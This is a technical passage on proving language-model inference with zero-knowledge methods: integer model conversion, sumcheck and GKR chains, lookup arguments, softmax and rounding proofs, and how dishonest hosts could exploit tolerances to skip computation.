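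Results on two Qwen3 models suggest that some of the loss comes from poor tuning. Solberg changed how the queries and keys shared their available precision, which reduced the increase in perplexity from 8.6% to 6.6% for one model and from 4.1% to 1.9% for the other, without adding work to the proof. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, also answered in a different style, which perplexity would not have revealed. On GSM8K, it began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the BF16 version, and it got those answers wrong more often.

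There is less evidence about FlashProve, whose developers ran no task benchmarks, according to Solberg. Solberg reports that its greedy token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 text and 9.4% on another. These rates are lower than Sable's 13.7%, but they come from a different and much larger model, so they don't show that FlashProve's conversion is better.

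Yoon and colleagues found that 8-bit weights kept perplexity within about 1.2 times the original, but 8-bit activations raised it more than tenfold in most models, and most needed activations of at least 12 or 14 bits. This seems to contradict Sable's results, because Sable also multiplies 8-bit activations and loses only 8.3%. Scaling probably explains the difference. Yoon and colleagues gave each whole array of activations a single scale, fixed in advance from sample text, because choosing scales at run time can make a proof require much more computation. If one activation in the array reaches 1,000, an 8-bit format has steps of about 8, and everything below 4 becomes zero. Sable chooses a new scale for every row and has already spread out the outliers. Yoon and colleagues also left attention scores and some other steps in floating point, so a complete integer model with their formats might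 do worse than they measured.

### Serving the integer model

At these agreement rates, a host cannot serve the BF16 model and use the integer model only for proofs. If every token of a reply matched with probability 86.3%, independently of the others, a 20-token reply would match in full about 5% of the time, and a 100-token reply about once in 2.5 million. Even at FP8's 95.5%, only one 100-token reply in a hundred would match. Real replies would probably match more often, since a model's predictions tend to be more confident on its own text than on a Wikipedia article, but they would have to match far more often before a host could rely on this approach.

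This is why Solberg requires the host to serve the integer model. The integer model isn't necessarily slower than a floating-point one. On one GPU, with one request at a time, Solberg's engine generated 27.5 tokens per second, against 25.3 for FP8 and 21.0 for BF16. With 32 requests, it reached 79% of FP8's rate. It was much slower at reading the prompts, taking 38.8 seconds for the batch against 14.6 for FP8.

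### Prompts the integer model cannot process

Serving the integer model removes the mismatch, but the integer model's output could still be undefined for some prompts. When a value exceeds the limits of its format, Sable often clips it to the largest allowed value, so the result is still defined. In a few places Sable doesn't clip, and an honest prover has to abort if a value is out of range. The table for SiLU, a function applied inside each layer, covers only inputs between −2¹⁴ and 2¹⁴, and the rescaling after some multiplications allows only a certain range of powers of two.

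Solberg looked for such prompts by running 3,464 sequences from WikiText-2, GSM8K and MMLU through the model, about 3.45 million tokens. Solberg also ran 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens designed to be unusual: a single repeated token, random tokens, random digits, random bytes and repeated phrases of the kind used in prompt-injection attacks. None of them reached a limit on Qwen2.5-32B or either Qwen3 model.

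An earlier version for Qwen3 failed whenever a prompt began with one of a few rare tokens, seven in one model's vocabulary and two in the other's. These tokens had unusually small activations, and Solberg fixed the problem by changing the scaling rule for rows with such small activations.

Zero failures in 3,464 sequences is encouraging but weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the sequences were independent, a failure rate of about one in 1,150 would produce no failures 5% of the time. Many of the sequences share the same worked examples at the start, so the evidence is weaker still. A test of this size is far too small to establish Song's target of one failure per million responses. The scan also covered only prompts, not generated text, and did not include a search for failing prompts using the weights, which an attacker could do. With an open model, a client can run the integer model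 to confirm that an abort was genuine, but with a closed model the client can't tell a genuine abort from a false claim of one.

### Proving the floating-point operations

The alternative is to keep the model unchanged and prove its floating-point arithmetic directly. This is possible in principle because floating-point rounding follows exact rules, but it can require many more roundings. An integer dot product with 5,120 terms needs one rounding at the end, whereas a floating-point one may need a rounding after every addition, and the proof must also handle the exponents each time.

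Yoon and colleagues estimated that a floating-point proof of the seven main matrix multiplications in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, for a single token, would take 33.87 hours. The integer proof took 95 seconds, so it was nearly 1,300 times faster. For all 48 layers, the floating-point proof would take about 67 days. The ratio is rough, because they proved only eight output columns of each multiplication in floating point and extrapolated, and because the two proofs used different software, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to make the floating-point approach attractive.

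Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the BF16 operations in training runs directly. They consider an integer substitute acceptable for inference, but not for showing which operations a GPU performed during training. Their plan reduces the work of proving by checking randomly chosen parts of the computation, with special components for BF16 arithmetic. The plan is still a design, and they estimate that a working prototype would take about three years.

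### Accepting a tolerance

The remaining option is to let the host's numbers differ a little from the verifier's. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, does this without a cryptographic proof. The host sends a fingerprint of its activations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a verifier who has the weights recomputes the activations and checks that they are close to the host's. In its developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and never flagged an honest host, even across different GPUs.

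Song's FlashProve-Next builds a tolerance into the proof, and the hard part is choosing its size. A fixed percentage fails when large terms cancel. For example, the exact sum of 1,000 and −999 is 1, but BF16 can change each number by up to one part in 256, so the rounding errors could add up to 1,999/256, or about 7.8. A tolerance of 1% of the answer could therefore reject an honest host, while a tolerance of 8 would be far too loose for most other sums. Someone could deliberately write prompts that cause such cancellations. Since rounding depends on the batch, one customer's failed proof could also reveal something about another customer's requests.

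FlashProve-Next therefore calculates a separate tolerance for each operation, based on the size of the terms and published limits on each kind of hardware's rounding error. It starts every check from the host's own recorded inputs, which keeps small errors from building up over many layers. On five models, Song found no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks. The guarantee that honest hosts will pass still assumes that GPU kernels stay within the published limits, which nobody has proved.

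A dishonest host can exploit the tolerance to skip work. Attention gives most earlier tokens tiny weights, and skipping those with the smallest weights changes the result by no more than rounding would. Song found that a host running Qwen3-4B could avoid 12–15% of the computation this way with a context of about 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more value from each attention step reduced these figures to 6–8% and 19–37%. Because the output barely changes, the client may object only to being charged for the skipped work.

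Checking each operation separately also lets a host skip layers. Any weight matrix times zero is zero, so the host can record zeros as a layer's inputs and outputs and pass every check on the multiplications. In Song's test this saved 38% of the computation while only about one part in 10,000 counted as wrong. FlashProve-Next now catches this by also counting an operation as wrong if the steps that produced its inputs, up to three stages back, were wrong. It doesn't catch a host that zeroes everything computed from the prompt above an early layer. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could save about 70% of the work of processing the context while only about 4% counted as wrong. Song excludes this attack from the guarantee as too exotic to be likely, and has not measured its effect on the replies.

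## Proving the matrix multiplications

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A verifier with the weights could check each product by recomputing it, but that would take as much work as running the model. Sumcheck lets the verifier check a whole product at one random point without seeing the weights.

### Extending a table to a polynomial

A table of numbers has values only at its own positions, so the prover and verifier first turn it into a function that has a value everywhere. For a table with 5 at position 0 and 6 at position 1, this function is the straight line 5(1 − X) + 6X = 5 + X, called the table's multilinear extension. Modulo 101, the line also has a value at each of the other 99 positions, such as 9 at position 4.

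A table with four entries needs two variables, one for each binary digit of the position:

f(X, Y) = (1 − X)(1 − Y)·f₀₀ + (1 − X)Y·f₀₁ + X(1 − Y)·f₁₀ + XY·f₁₁

Setting each variable to 0 or 1 makes three of the four terms zero and leaves the corresponding table entry. In general, a table with 2ⁿ entries has an extension in n variables. "Multilinear" means that no variable has an exponent above 1, and exactly one such polynomial fits each table.

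The extensions of two different tables differ at almost every point. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial, which is zero on at most a fraction n/|F| of points, where |F| is the size of the field. Changing one entry in a table of a million therefore changes the extension at all but at most a fraction 20/|F| of points. *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023) calls the value at a random point a fingerprint of the table. Unlike a hash, this fingerprint is reliable only if the prover fixes the table before learning the point.

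### Sumcheck, round by round

Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial g in n variables adds up to H when each variable takes the values 0 and 1. The sum has 2ⁿ terms. Sumcheck removes one variable in each round:

1. The prover leaves the first variable free, adds up g over all zeros and ones for the others, and sends the result, a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H and that the degree of g₁ is at most d, the highest power of any one variable in g. It then sends a random field element r₁.
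3. The new claim is that g, with its first variable fixed at r₁, adds up to g₁(r₁) over the remaining variables. The parties repeat the first two steps for this claim.
4. After n rounds no variables remain. The verifier checks that the last value equals g(r₁, …, rₙ), which it has to obtain in some other way.

If H is false, the correct g₁ fails the check in step 2, so a cheating prover must send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. The random r₁ is one of those points with probability at most d/|F|, and otherwise the next claim is false too. Over n rounds, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most nd/|F|.

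The limit on the degree is essential. Without it, a cheating prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 modulo 101 that agrees with the correct one everywhere except at 0, and choose its value at 0 to fit any false sum.

### A two-by-two product

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). All the calculations below are modulo 101. Each entry of C is a sum over an inner index k, and the same formula holds for the extensions at any point (r, s):

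C(r, s) = A(r, 0)·B(0, s) + A(r, 1)·B(1, s)

The prover sends C, and the check then goes as follows.

1. The verifier picks the random point (2, 3). At row 2, the extension gives the two rows the weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2. At column 3, it gives the two columns the weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3.
2. The verifier computes C(2, 3) = 2·19 − 3·22 − 4·43 + 6·50 = 100.
3. The prover combines the rows of A into −(1, 2) + 2·(3, 4) = (5, 6), and the columns of B into −2·(5, 7) + 3·(6, 8) = (8, 10). The dot product is 5·8 + 6·10 = 100, as it should be.
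4. The prover extends both vectors to lines and sends the product of the lines, (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X². The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 40 and 60, add up to 100.
5. The verifier sends the challenge 4, where the polynomial equals 9·16 = 144, or 43 modulo 101.
6. The verifier obtains A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16 and confirms that their product is 43.

A verifier that has both matrices can compute the 9 from A and the 16 from B itself. In a language model, B holds the weights, which the verifier doesn't have, so the prover supplies the 16 and proves separately that it matches the committed weights.

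Suppose the prover changes the first entry of C from 19 to 20. That entry has weight 2 at the point (2, 3), so the claim becomes 102, which is 1 modulo 101. The values of the correct polynomial at 0 and 1 still add up to 100 rather than 1, so the check in step 4 fails.

A cleverer cheat could send 40 + 19X + 3X² instead. Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 62, which add up to 102, so it passes step 4. At the challenge 4 it equals 63, but the true values 9 and 16 give 43, so the verifier rejects. The false polynomial differs from the correct one by X + X², which is zero only at 0 and 100. The cheat therefore succeeds for 2 of the 101 possible challenges, which equals the bound nd/|F| for one variable and degree 2. The false entry would also have gone undetected if the first random point had been in row 1 or column 1, where the entry has weight zero. This adds another risk of about 2%.

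Real systems make these risks negligible by using larger fields. Sable calculates modulo a prime of about 2³¹, but Solberg draws the sumcheck challenges from an extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, each made of four numbers modulo that prime. A sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds, each with a polynomial of degree 2, so a false sum passes the check with probability at most 26/2¹²⁴, which is less than one in 10³⁵.

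### Why the proof adds so little work

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Once the prover has the product, proving it correct takes far fewer. Combining the rows of A takes one multiplication per entry, or n² in total, and combining the columns of B takes another n². This leaves two vectors of length n. The first round of sumcheck takes a few operations per entry, and each challenge halves the length of the vectors, so the rounds together handle fewer than n + n/2 + n/4 + … = 2n entries per vector.

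The proof takes about 2n² multiplications plus a small multiple of n. For n = 1,024, that is 2.1 million, compared with 1.07 billion for the matrix product itself. Doubling n multiplies the work of computing the product by eight and the work of the proof by about four.

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, introduced this protocol and measured it on a single processor thread. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds, and proving the result took another 0.03 seconds. At 2,048 by 2,048, the times were 18.23 and 0.13 seconds, close to the predicted eightfold and fourfold increases. The prover can use any multiplication algorithm because the proof depends only on the result. These timings don't include the non-linear steps or the commitments that a proof for a whole model needs.

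A general-purpose proof system would instead write the product as a circuit, in which each gate adds or multiplies two numbers. The circuit has n³ multiplication gates, and the prover has to compute and store the value of every gate. Thaler timed this approach too, on 512-by-512 matrices, whose circuit has 134 million multiplication gates. Evaluating the circuit took 6.07 seconds, and proving it took 37.85 seconds, or 22.98 with a shortcut for the additions. The special protocol's 0.03 seconds was for a product with eight times as many multiplications.

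A circuit can avoid most of these gates if it checks a product instead of computing it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a circuit for multiplying an a-by-n matrix by an n-by-b matrix in which the number of equations grows with a·n + n·b instead of a·n·b. For a text of 1,499 tokens and a 5,120-by-5,120 weight matrix, a·n + n·b is 34 million, while a·n·b is 39 billion.

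Two recent systems for language models also avoid writing out every operation. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report proving GPT-2 about 185 times faster than the general-purpose tool ZKML. They also changed the proofs of the non-linear layers, so the matrix protocol accounts for only part of the gain. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) use sumcheck and lookups to certify a finished reply. They note that a circuit for token-by-token generation would either grow with the square of the text's length or need a compute-intensive model of the computer's memory.

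Freivalds' check for a single product AB = C is even simpler. The verifier picks a random vector x and tests whether A(Bx) = Cx, and the prover does no extra work. But the verifier needs all three matrices, so for a model with hundreds of successive products, the host would have to send the weights and every intermediate result. Sumcheck avoids this because its final claims can be passed on to another proof.

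### Passing a claim backward

In the two-by-two example, the verifier ended with the claim A(2, 4) = 9. Suppose an earlier layer produced A by multiplying D, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), by E, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). A second sumcheck can prove the claim without anyone sending A.

The prover combines the rows of D at position 2 into (1, 2) and the columns of E at position 4 into (5, 2). Their dot product is 1·5 + 2·2 = 9, as claimed. The round polynomial is (1 + X)(5 − 3X), which equals 5 at X = 0 and 4 at X = 1. At a new challenge, say 6, it equals 7·(−13) = −91, or 10 modulo 101. The verifier then needs D(2, 6) = 7 and E(6, 4) = −13. If D comes directly from the prompt, the verifier can compute D(2, 6) itself. E is another weight matrix.

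The GKR protocol introduced this backward chain for circuits arranged in layers. It starts with a claim about the output and uses one sumcheck per layer to turn it into a claim about the layer before. Since every gate has two inputs, each sumcheck ends with claims at two points of the earlier layer. Proving both separately would double the number of claims at every layer, so the prover instead sends the values of the earlier layer's extension along the line through the two points, and the verifier picks one random point on that line for the next sumcheck.

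If the claim about the output is false, the claim about the previous layer is also false, except with a small probability, and so on back to the input. At the input, the verifier checks the claim against data it knows or a commitment it trusts. The probabilities add up over the layers, which is another reason to use a large field.

Balbás and colleagues showed that each step of such a chain can be a whole operation, such as a matrix product or a convolution, instead of a layer of gates. Each operation needs its own protocol that turns a fingerprint of the output into fingerprints of the inputs. Their method also merges any number of fingerprints of the same data with one further sumcheck.

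In Sable, the chain runs through the whole model:

1. The proof that the reply contains the right tokens ends in claims about the scores the model gave to candidate tokens.
2. The scores are the product of the last layer's activations and an output matrix. A sumcheck replaces the claims about the scores with one claim about the activations and one about the weights.
3. The proof then goes through the model's layers from last to first, 64 of them in Qwen2.5-32B. Each matrix product works as in step 2, and separate protocols carry the claims through the rounding and other non-linear steps in between.
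4. The chain ends at the embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The verifier knows which tokens the text contains, so it knows which rows the model must have read and in what order. A last sumcheck over the vocabulary gives a claim about the committed table.

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and unlike in the other products, both matrices depend on the text. The proof must therefore trace both of the resulting claims back through earlier computations. Since no position depends on later ones, nearly half of the score matrix is not needed. Sable divides this matrix into tiles of 128 by 128 and proves only those on or below the diagonal. For 4,096 tokens, that is 528 of the 1,024 tiles in each attention head.

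Several later steps may read the same data. For example, each layer adds its result to its input, so both the layer's calculations and the addition read that input. Sable collects the claims about each piece of committed data until the proof has covered every step that reads it, then reduces them to a single point.

The proof runs backward, but the full record of the forward run doesn't fit in memory, so Sable goes through the model twice. On the forward pass, it commits to each layer's values and then discards everything except the layer's input. On the backward pass, it recomputes the values of one layer at a time from that stored input. This takes extra work, but the prover never has to hold detailed records for more than one layer at once.

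### Convolutions

Image-recognition networks slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. Each output is the dot product of the kernel and the patch of the image under it. With an m-by-m kernel and about n² positions, this takes about n²m² multiplications. Networks repeat this calculation for many channels, such as the red, green and blue parts of a picture. With c input channels and d output channels, the total is about n²m²cd.

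Liu, Xie and Zhang's *zkCNN* (2021) uses the fact that a Fourier transform turns a convolution into an entry-by-entry multiplication. The prover uses sumcheck to show that it transformed the image and the kernel correctly, multiplied the results, and transformed the product back. For one channel, the proof takes on the order of n² operations, fewer than the convolution itself. According to Balbás and colleagues, the drawbacks are that the prover must pad a small kernel to the size of the image, and that the work grows with n²cd when there are many channels.

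Balbás and colleagues rewrite the convolution as a matrix product. For example, a 2-by-2 kernel fits on a 3-by-3 image in four positions. Writing the four pixels under each position as a row gives a 4-by-4 matrix, and multiplying it by the four kernel weights gives the four outputs. Further output channels only add columns of weights, so the matrix protocol can prove them all together. The proof takes on the order of c(n²m² + m²d) operations.

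For a layer with 28-by-28 images, 3-by-3 kernels, and 512 channels in and out, the transform method needs about 206 million operations and the matrix method about 6 million, leaving out constant factors. The convolution itself takes 1.85 billion multiplications. The matrix method does worse when kernels are large, because each pixel then appears in many rows. In single-channel tests, it was about five times faster than zkCNN for 4-by-4 kernels, but zkCNN was faster for large ones. Those timings leave out the proof that the prover copied the pixels into the right rows, which Balbás and colleagues expect to require little computation.

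*VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that handles many channels at once. The prover's work grows only with the size of the convolution's inputs and outputs, which in the example layer are about 0.8 million image values and 2.4 million kernel weights. A better growth rate isn't possible because the prover has to read its data at least once. On VGG-16, the system was 6.7 times faster than zkCNN.

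### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Sable also supports, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. The proof has to show that each token went to the correct experts and that the model used those experts' weights. Without the first check, a host could keep only a few experts in memory and send every token to them.

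The router's scores come from an ordinary matrix product. To prove which experts the model uses, the prover commits to a yes-or-no value for each expert and to the position of the lowest-ranked selected expert. Suppose four experts score 7, 9, 7 and 3, and the model uses two. Ties go to the earlier expert, so the model uses the first and second experts, and the first expert's score, 7, is the threshold. The proof shows that exactly two experts have a "yes", that each of them either scored above 7 or scored 7 and is no later in the list than the first expert, and that no other expert meets this condition.

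Sable treats the weight matrices of all 128 experts as one large table, with seven extra variables for the expert's number. If the router picked expert 5, the prover forms a list with a 1 at position 5 and zeros at the other 127. Multiplying each expert's weights by its entry in this list and adding the results gives the weights of expert 5. One sumcheck reduces the claim about the expert's output to claims about its input and its weights. A second sumcheck, over the expert numbers, connects the claim about the weights to the large table. The experts that a token doesn't use contribute only zeros, so the prover never has to compute their outputs for that token.

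Using fewer weights per token reduces the work of proving less than it reduces the work of running the model. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many weights per token as the dense model Qwen3-32B, but Solberg reports that proving 4,096 tokens took only 30% less time, 84.7 seconds instead of 121.8. One reason is that every proof has to open the committed weights of all 128 experts, and in a text of that length each expert handles 256 tokens on average.

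## Proving softmax, activations and rounding

Sumcheck suits matrix products because they consist only of additions and multiplications. Between the products, a language model compares, divides, rounds and takes exponentials, and these operations don't carry over to a finite field. Modulo 101, −1 and 100 are the same element, so elements can't be consistently ordered by size. Seven divided by two is 54, because 2·54 = 108, which equals 7 modulo 101, but the model needs 3.5 rounded to 4. Exponentials are not polynomials. A polynomial can match any table of 256 values, but it may need degree 255, and sumcheck's messages grow with the degree.

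Provers therefore compute the answer in the ordinary way, add it to the witness and prove only that it is correct. Qu and colleagues call this answer advice. To prove that √30 rounds to 5, a prover only needs to show that (2·5 − 1)² ≤ 4·30 < (2·5 + 1)², or 81 ≤ 120 < 121. The check would fail for 6, because the lower bound would be 121. Earlier systems that simulated floating-point arithmetic could need thousands of equations for a division or an exponential. With advice, Qu and colleagues could prove all the normalization layers of GPT-2 in under 30 seconds, compared with more than 4,000 seconds for an earlier system.

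To prove that a ≤ b, the prover shows that b − a lies in an interval of small non-negative numbers. If a is slightly larger than b, the difference wraps around to a number just below p, which is outside that interval. A proof that a number lies in a given interval is called a range check, and every operation in this section needs at least one.

### Bits or a table

The older way to do a range check is to split the number into bits. For example, ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. To prove it for an 8-bit input from −128 to 127, the prover commits to eight bits. Eight equations of the form b(b − 1) = 0 show that each bit is 0 or 1. Another equation shows that the bits add up to the input, with the top bit counting as −128. The last sets the output to the input if the top bit is 0, and to 0 otherwise.

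A lookup argument instead uses a public table that lists each of the 256 possible inputs with its output. The prover shows that its input-output pair is in the table.

| ReLU on 8-bit inputs | Bits | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Committed values per activation, besides input and output | 8 | 0 |
| Checks per activation | 10 equations | 1 lookup |
| Committed values shared by all activations | 0 | 256 counts |
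| Committed values for a million activations | 8 million | 256 |

The counts record how often the prover used each row. A lookup takes more work than one equation, and a 256-row table would be wasteful for a single activation, but models apply the same function billions of times and can reuse the table. The table also works for any function. If the proof instead split the input into bits, it would still have to compute a smooth activation such as SiLU from them.

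### The LogUp identity

LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022, turns a whole list of lookups into one equation between sums of fractions:

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

The left side has one term for each looked-up value aᵢ. The right side has one term for each table entry v, where m(v) is the number of times v was looked up. The prover commits to the values and the counts before the verifier picks a random Z.

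Let the table be {0, 1, 2, 3} and the lookups be 1, 3 and 3, so the counts are 0, 1, 0 and 2. Suppose the verifier picks Z = 10. Modulo 101, 1/9 is 45 and 1/7 is 29, since 9·45 and 7·29 are both 1 modulo 101. The left side is 1/9 + 1/7 + 1/7 = 45 + 29 + 29 = 103, and the right side is 0/10 + 1/9 + 0/8 + 2/7 = 45 + 58 = 103. Both sides are therefore 2 modulo 101.

Suppose the prover replaces the last 3 with 5, which isn't in the table. Since 1/5 is 81, the left side becomes 45 + 29 + 81 = 155, which reduces to 54, while the right side is still 2. Committing to different counts doesn't help the prover, because the left side now contains 1/(Z − 5) and no fraction on the right has that denominator. Whatever the counts, the two sides agree at no more than four values of Z, a negligible share of the elements in the fields real systems use.

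The number of lookups must stay below p, or the argument fails. If p is 101, for example, the false terms from 101 lookups of the value 5 add up to 101/(Z − 5), which is zero modulo 101. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Sable divides the lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

### Adding the fractions in a tree

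Computing each fraction would take a division, so the prover keeps numerators and denominators apart and adds with the school rule a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/bd. For the three correct lookups, with 0/1 to make the number of fractions even:

1. 1/9 + 1/7 = 16/63, and 1/7 + 0/1 = 1/7.
2. 16/63 + 1/7 = 175/441. Modulo 101 this is 74/37, which equals 2, as before.

These additions form a tree, which the GKR protocol can prove layer by layer, starting from the final fraction, 74/37. In the bottom layer the denominators are Z minus the looked-up values, so the last claim is about values the prover has already committed to. Another tree handles the table.

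*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses the same identity in a protocol called tlookup, but without a tree. After the verifier picks the challenge, the prover commits to every fraction as a field element, such as the 45 and 29 above. A single sumcheck then shows that each element is the correct inverse and that the two sums match. This runs well in parallel on a GPU, but the prover must commit to an extra value for every lookup.

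To look up a pair (x, y), such as an input and its output, the prover combines x and y into the single number x + βy, where β is another random challenge. β has to be unpredictable. If it were always 1, a false claim that the ReLU of −4 is 1 would pass the lookup, because −4 + 1 equals −3 + 0, and (−3, 0) is a genuine row of the table.

Sable keeps almost everything in one table with 2²⁶ rows. Each row starts with a label, so a row for exponentials can't be used as one for SiLU. The table also lists the numbers below 2ᵏ for every k up to 24, so checking that a number lies in one of these ranges takes a single lookup.

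### Rounding and SiLU

Each of Sable's rounding steps divides by a power of two, 2ᵏ. In the earlier dot product, the sum 2,243 divided by 16 rounds to 140. The prover supplies 140, and the proof checks that 2,243 + 8 − 16·140, which equals 11, lies between 0 and 15. Supplying 139 would give 27 and 141 would give −5, so neither passes.

This range check on the remainder is not enough in a finite field. Modulo 101, dividing 37 by 4 should give 9, and 37 + 2 − 4·9 = 3 is in the permitted range of 0 to 3. But the wrong answer 35 also passes, because 39 − 4·35 = −101, which is zero modulo 101. Restricting the answer to whole numbers from 0 to 24 with a second range check rules this out, because 4 times any of them is less than 101. Rounding in Sable therefore takes one committed value and two lookups, plus a third lookup where k might be negative, since a negative k makes the step multiply instead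 of divide. The prover can't choose k, because another lookup ties it to the scale specified in the integer model.

SiLU multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It behaves like ReLU for large inputs, without the sharp corner at zero. Sable first rounds the sum from the preceding matrix product to a whole number c, then reads SiLU from a table. Two lookups are enough to prove both steps. The first checks the rounding remainder, and the second shows that c and the output form a row of the SiLU table. Since the table has rows only for inputs between −2¹⁴ and 2¹⁴, the second lookup also checks that c is in range. This requires k to be at most 15, which the proof checks once for each token and layer.

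Combining rounding and activation in a single table would make it far too large. Sun and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that also divides by a scale γ. If the result can take B different values, one table for the whole operation needs about B·γ rows, while separate tables for the quotient and the remainder need B + γ in total. With B and γ both 65,536, that is 131,072 rows instead of 4.3 billion.

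### One row of softmax

Attention uses the softmax weights to average vectors called values, one for each token that received a score. Suppose a token has three scores, 300, 200 and 50, in units of 0.01. In one coordinate, the values are 40, −20 and 100. Exact arithmetic gives an average of 28.17. Sable computes and proves this average as follows.

1. **Maximum.** The prover commits to the position of the highest score and to a copy of the key there (the vector that produced the score). A lookup into the list of real keys shows that the copy is genuine, and range checks show that the position isn't later than the token itself. A sumcheck then shows that the token's query times this key is 300.
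2. **Exponentials.** The gaps to the maximum are 0, 100 and 250, and the table gives 1,024, 377 and 84. Each takes one lookup. These lookups also show that no score is above 300. If the prover had named 200 as the maximum, the first gap would have been −100, which is about 2.1 billion modulo Sable's prime, and the table stops at about 8.4 million.
3. **Sums.** The weights add up to 1,485. The weighted sum of the values is 1,024·40 − 377·20 + 84·100 = 41,820. One sumcheck covers both sums.
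4. **Normalization.** Dividing by 1,485 means multiplying by its reciprocal, which Sable reads from a table for numbers from 2¹⁵ up to 2¹⁶. It doubles 1,485 five times to get 47,520, and the table gives 2³²/47,520, or 90,382. A range check keeps the doubling from wrapping around the prime.
5. **Rounding.** Sable divides 41,820 by 128 and rounds to 327, multiplies by 90,382, divides by 2¹³ and rounds again. The result is 3,608 in units of 1/128, or about 28.19. Products in this step can reach 2⁴⁰, far above the prime, so the proof splits one factor into two 12-bit parts.

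The prover commits to one weight per attention score and makes one table lookup for each weight. It uses sumchecks to prove that the scores come from the queries and keys. Proving Qwen2.5-32B inference on 4,096 tokens still takes about 22 billion lookups, because the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length.

Sable normalizes after averaging the values, so it rounds once for each of an attention head's 128 output coordinates. Rounding each weight separately would take thousands of roundings per head for a token late in a 4,096-token text, because that token has thousands of scores.

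### Smaller tables for exponentials

Sable's exponential table has 2²³ rows, but other systems use much smaller ones. Sun and colleagues split the gap into digits, which works because the exponential of a sum is a product. In the example, e⁻²·⁵ = e⁻² · e⁻⁰·⁵, so with decimal digits three tables of ten rows can replace one of a thousand. Their protocol, zkAttn, treats the highest and lowest digits more simply. If one of the highest digits isn't zero, the exponential is so small that the protocol sets the output to 0. The lowest digits barely change the result, so they need only a range check. Splitting into digits requires more lookups per score and a proof that the factors multiply to the right result. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which uses a similar split to prove training, this product leads to the highest-degree sumcheck in the protocol.

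*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* rewrites eˣ as a power of two. For example, e⁻²·⁵ is about 2⁻³·⁶⁰⁷. The whole part of the exponent, 3, means dividing by 8, and only the fractional part needs a table. *NanoZK* (2026) stores 1,024 points between e⁻⁸ and e⁰ and draws straight lines between them, with an error below 0.00003. A full table at the same resolution would by itself reach the system's circuit limit of 16,384 rows.

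zkAttn also avoids the division. Its prover subtracts a number from all the scores so that their exponentials add up to 1 without normalization. For the row above, with scores of 3, 2 and 0.5, that number is about 3.37. Finding it takes a logarithm, but the proof doesn't check the logarithm. It checks only that the resulting weights add up to 1, within a tolerance for rounding. The tolerance may allow more than one answer to pass, whereas Sable's checks allow exactly one. The same protocol also covers SiLU, because softmax applied to the two scores x and 0 gives 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as its first weight.

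### Fewer roundings and whole replies

Qu and colleagues reduce the number of range checks by merging consecutive roundings. For example, computing the standard deviation of a layer's activations normally means rounding the mean, then the variance, then the square root. They combine the formulas and round only the final result, which takes one range check instead of three. This is at least as accurate as rounding at each step, because the result is the nearest whole number to the exact answer.

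In attention, merging puts normalization after the averaging, as in Sable. Qu and colleagues report nearly 30% fewer roundings there. The saving should grow with text length. For GPT-2, which has 12 heads and a width of 768, their formulas imply 64% fewer roundings at 1,000 tokens. Merging doesn't work across an exponential, because the exponential's table needs a whole number as input.

Merged checks also involve larger numbers. With 16-bit activations and a width of 768, the values in the standard deviation check can reach about 60 bits. They fit in the field of about 254 bits that Qu and colleagues use, but they would wrap around many times in Sable's 31-bit field.

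Qu and colleagues' prover supplies every rounded value in advance, so no check has to wait for another. They therefore place the checks for different layers of the model side by side in the same layers of the proof's circuit. This keeps more processor threads busy than proving the model's layers one after another.

Gailly and colleagues criticise two earlier systems, describing zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to particular components, such as softmax. Their system, DeepProve, covers every operation of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 for a whole reply.

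Sable also covers whole replies. At temperature zero, it proves the choice of each token with one range check per vocabulary entry. Each check subtracts the other token's score from the chosen token's score. The difference must be at least 0, or at least 1 if the other token comes earlier in the vocabulary. If three tokens score 12, 15 and 15, the second passes with differences of 3 and 0, but the third fails because it only ties with the second. Qwen2.5-32B has 152,064 vocabulary entries, so a 500-token reply needs about 76 million checks.

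### Whether simpler activations are cheaper

Provers use many lookups on activations. Jo (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML*, shows that in one family of lookup arguments, choosing functions with a convenient mathematical structure, such as symmetry or a low degree, can't reduce the work per lookup.

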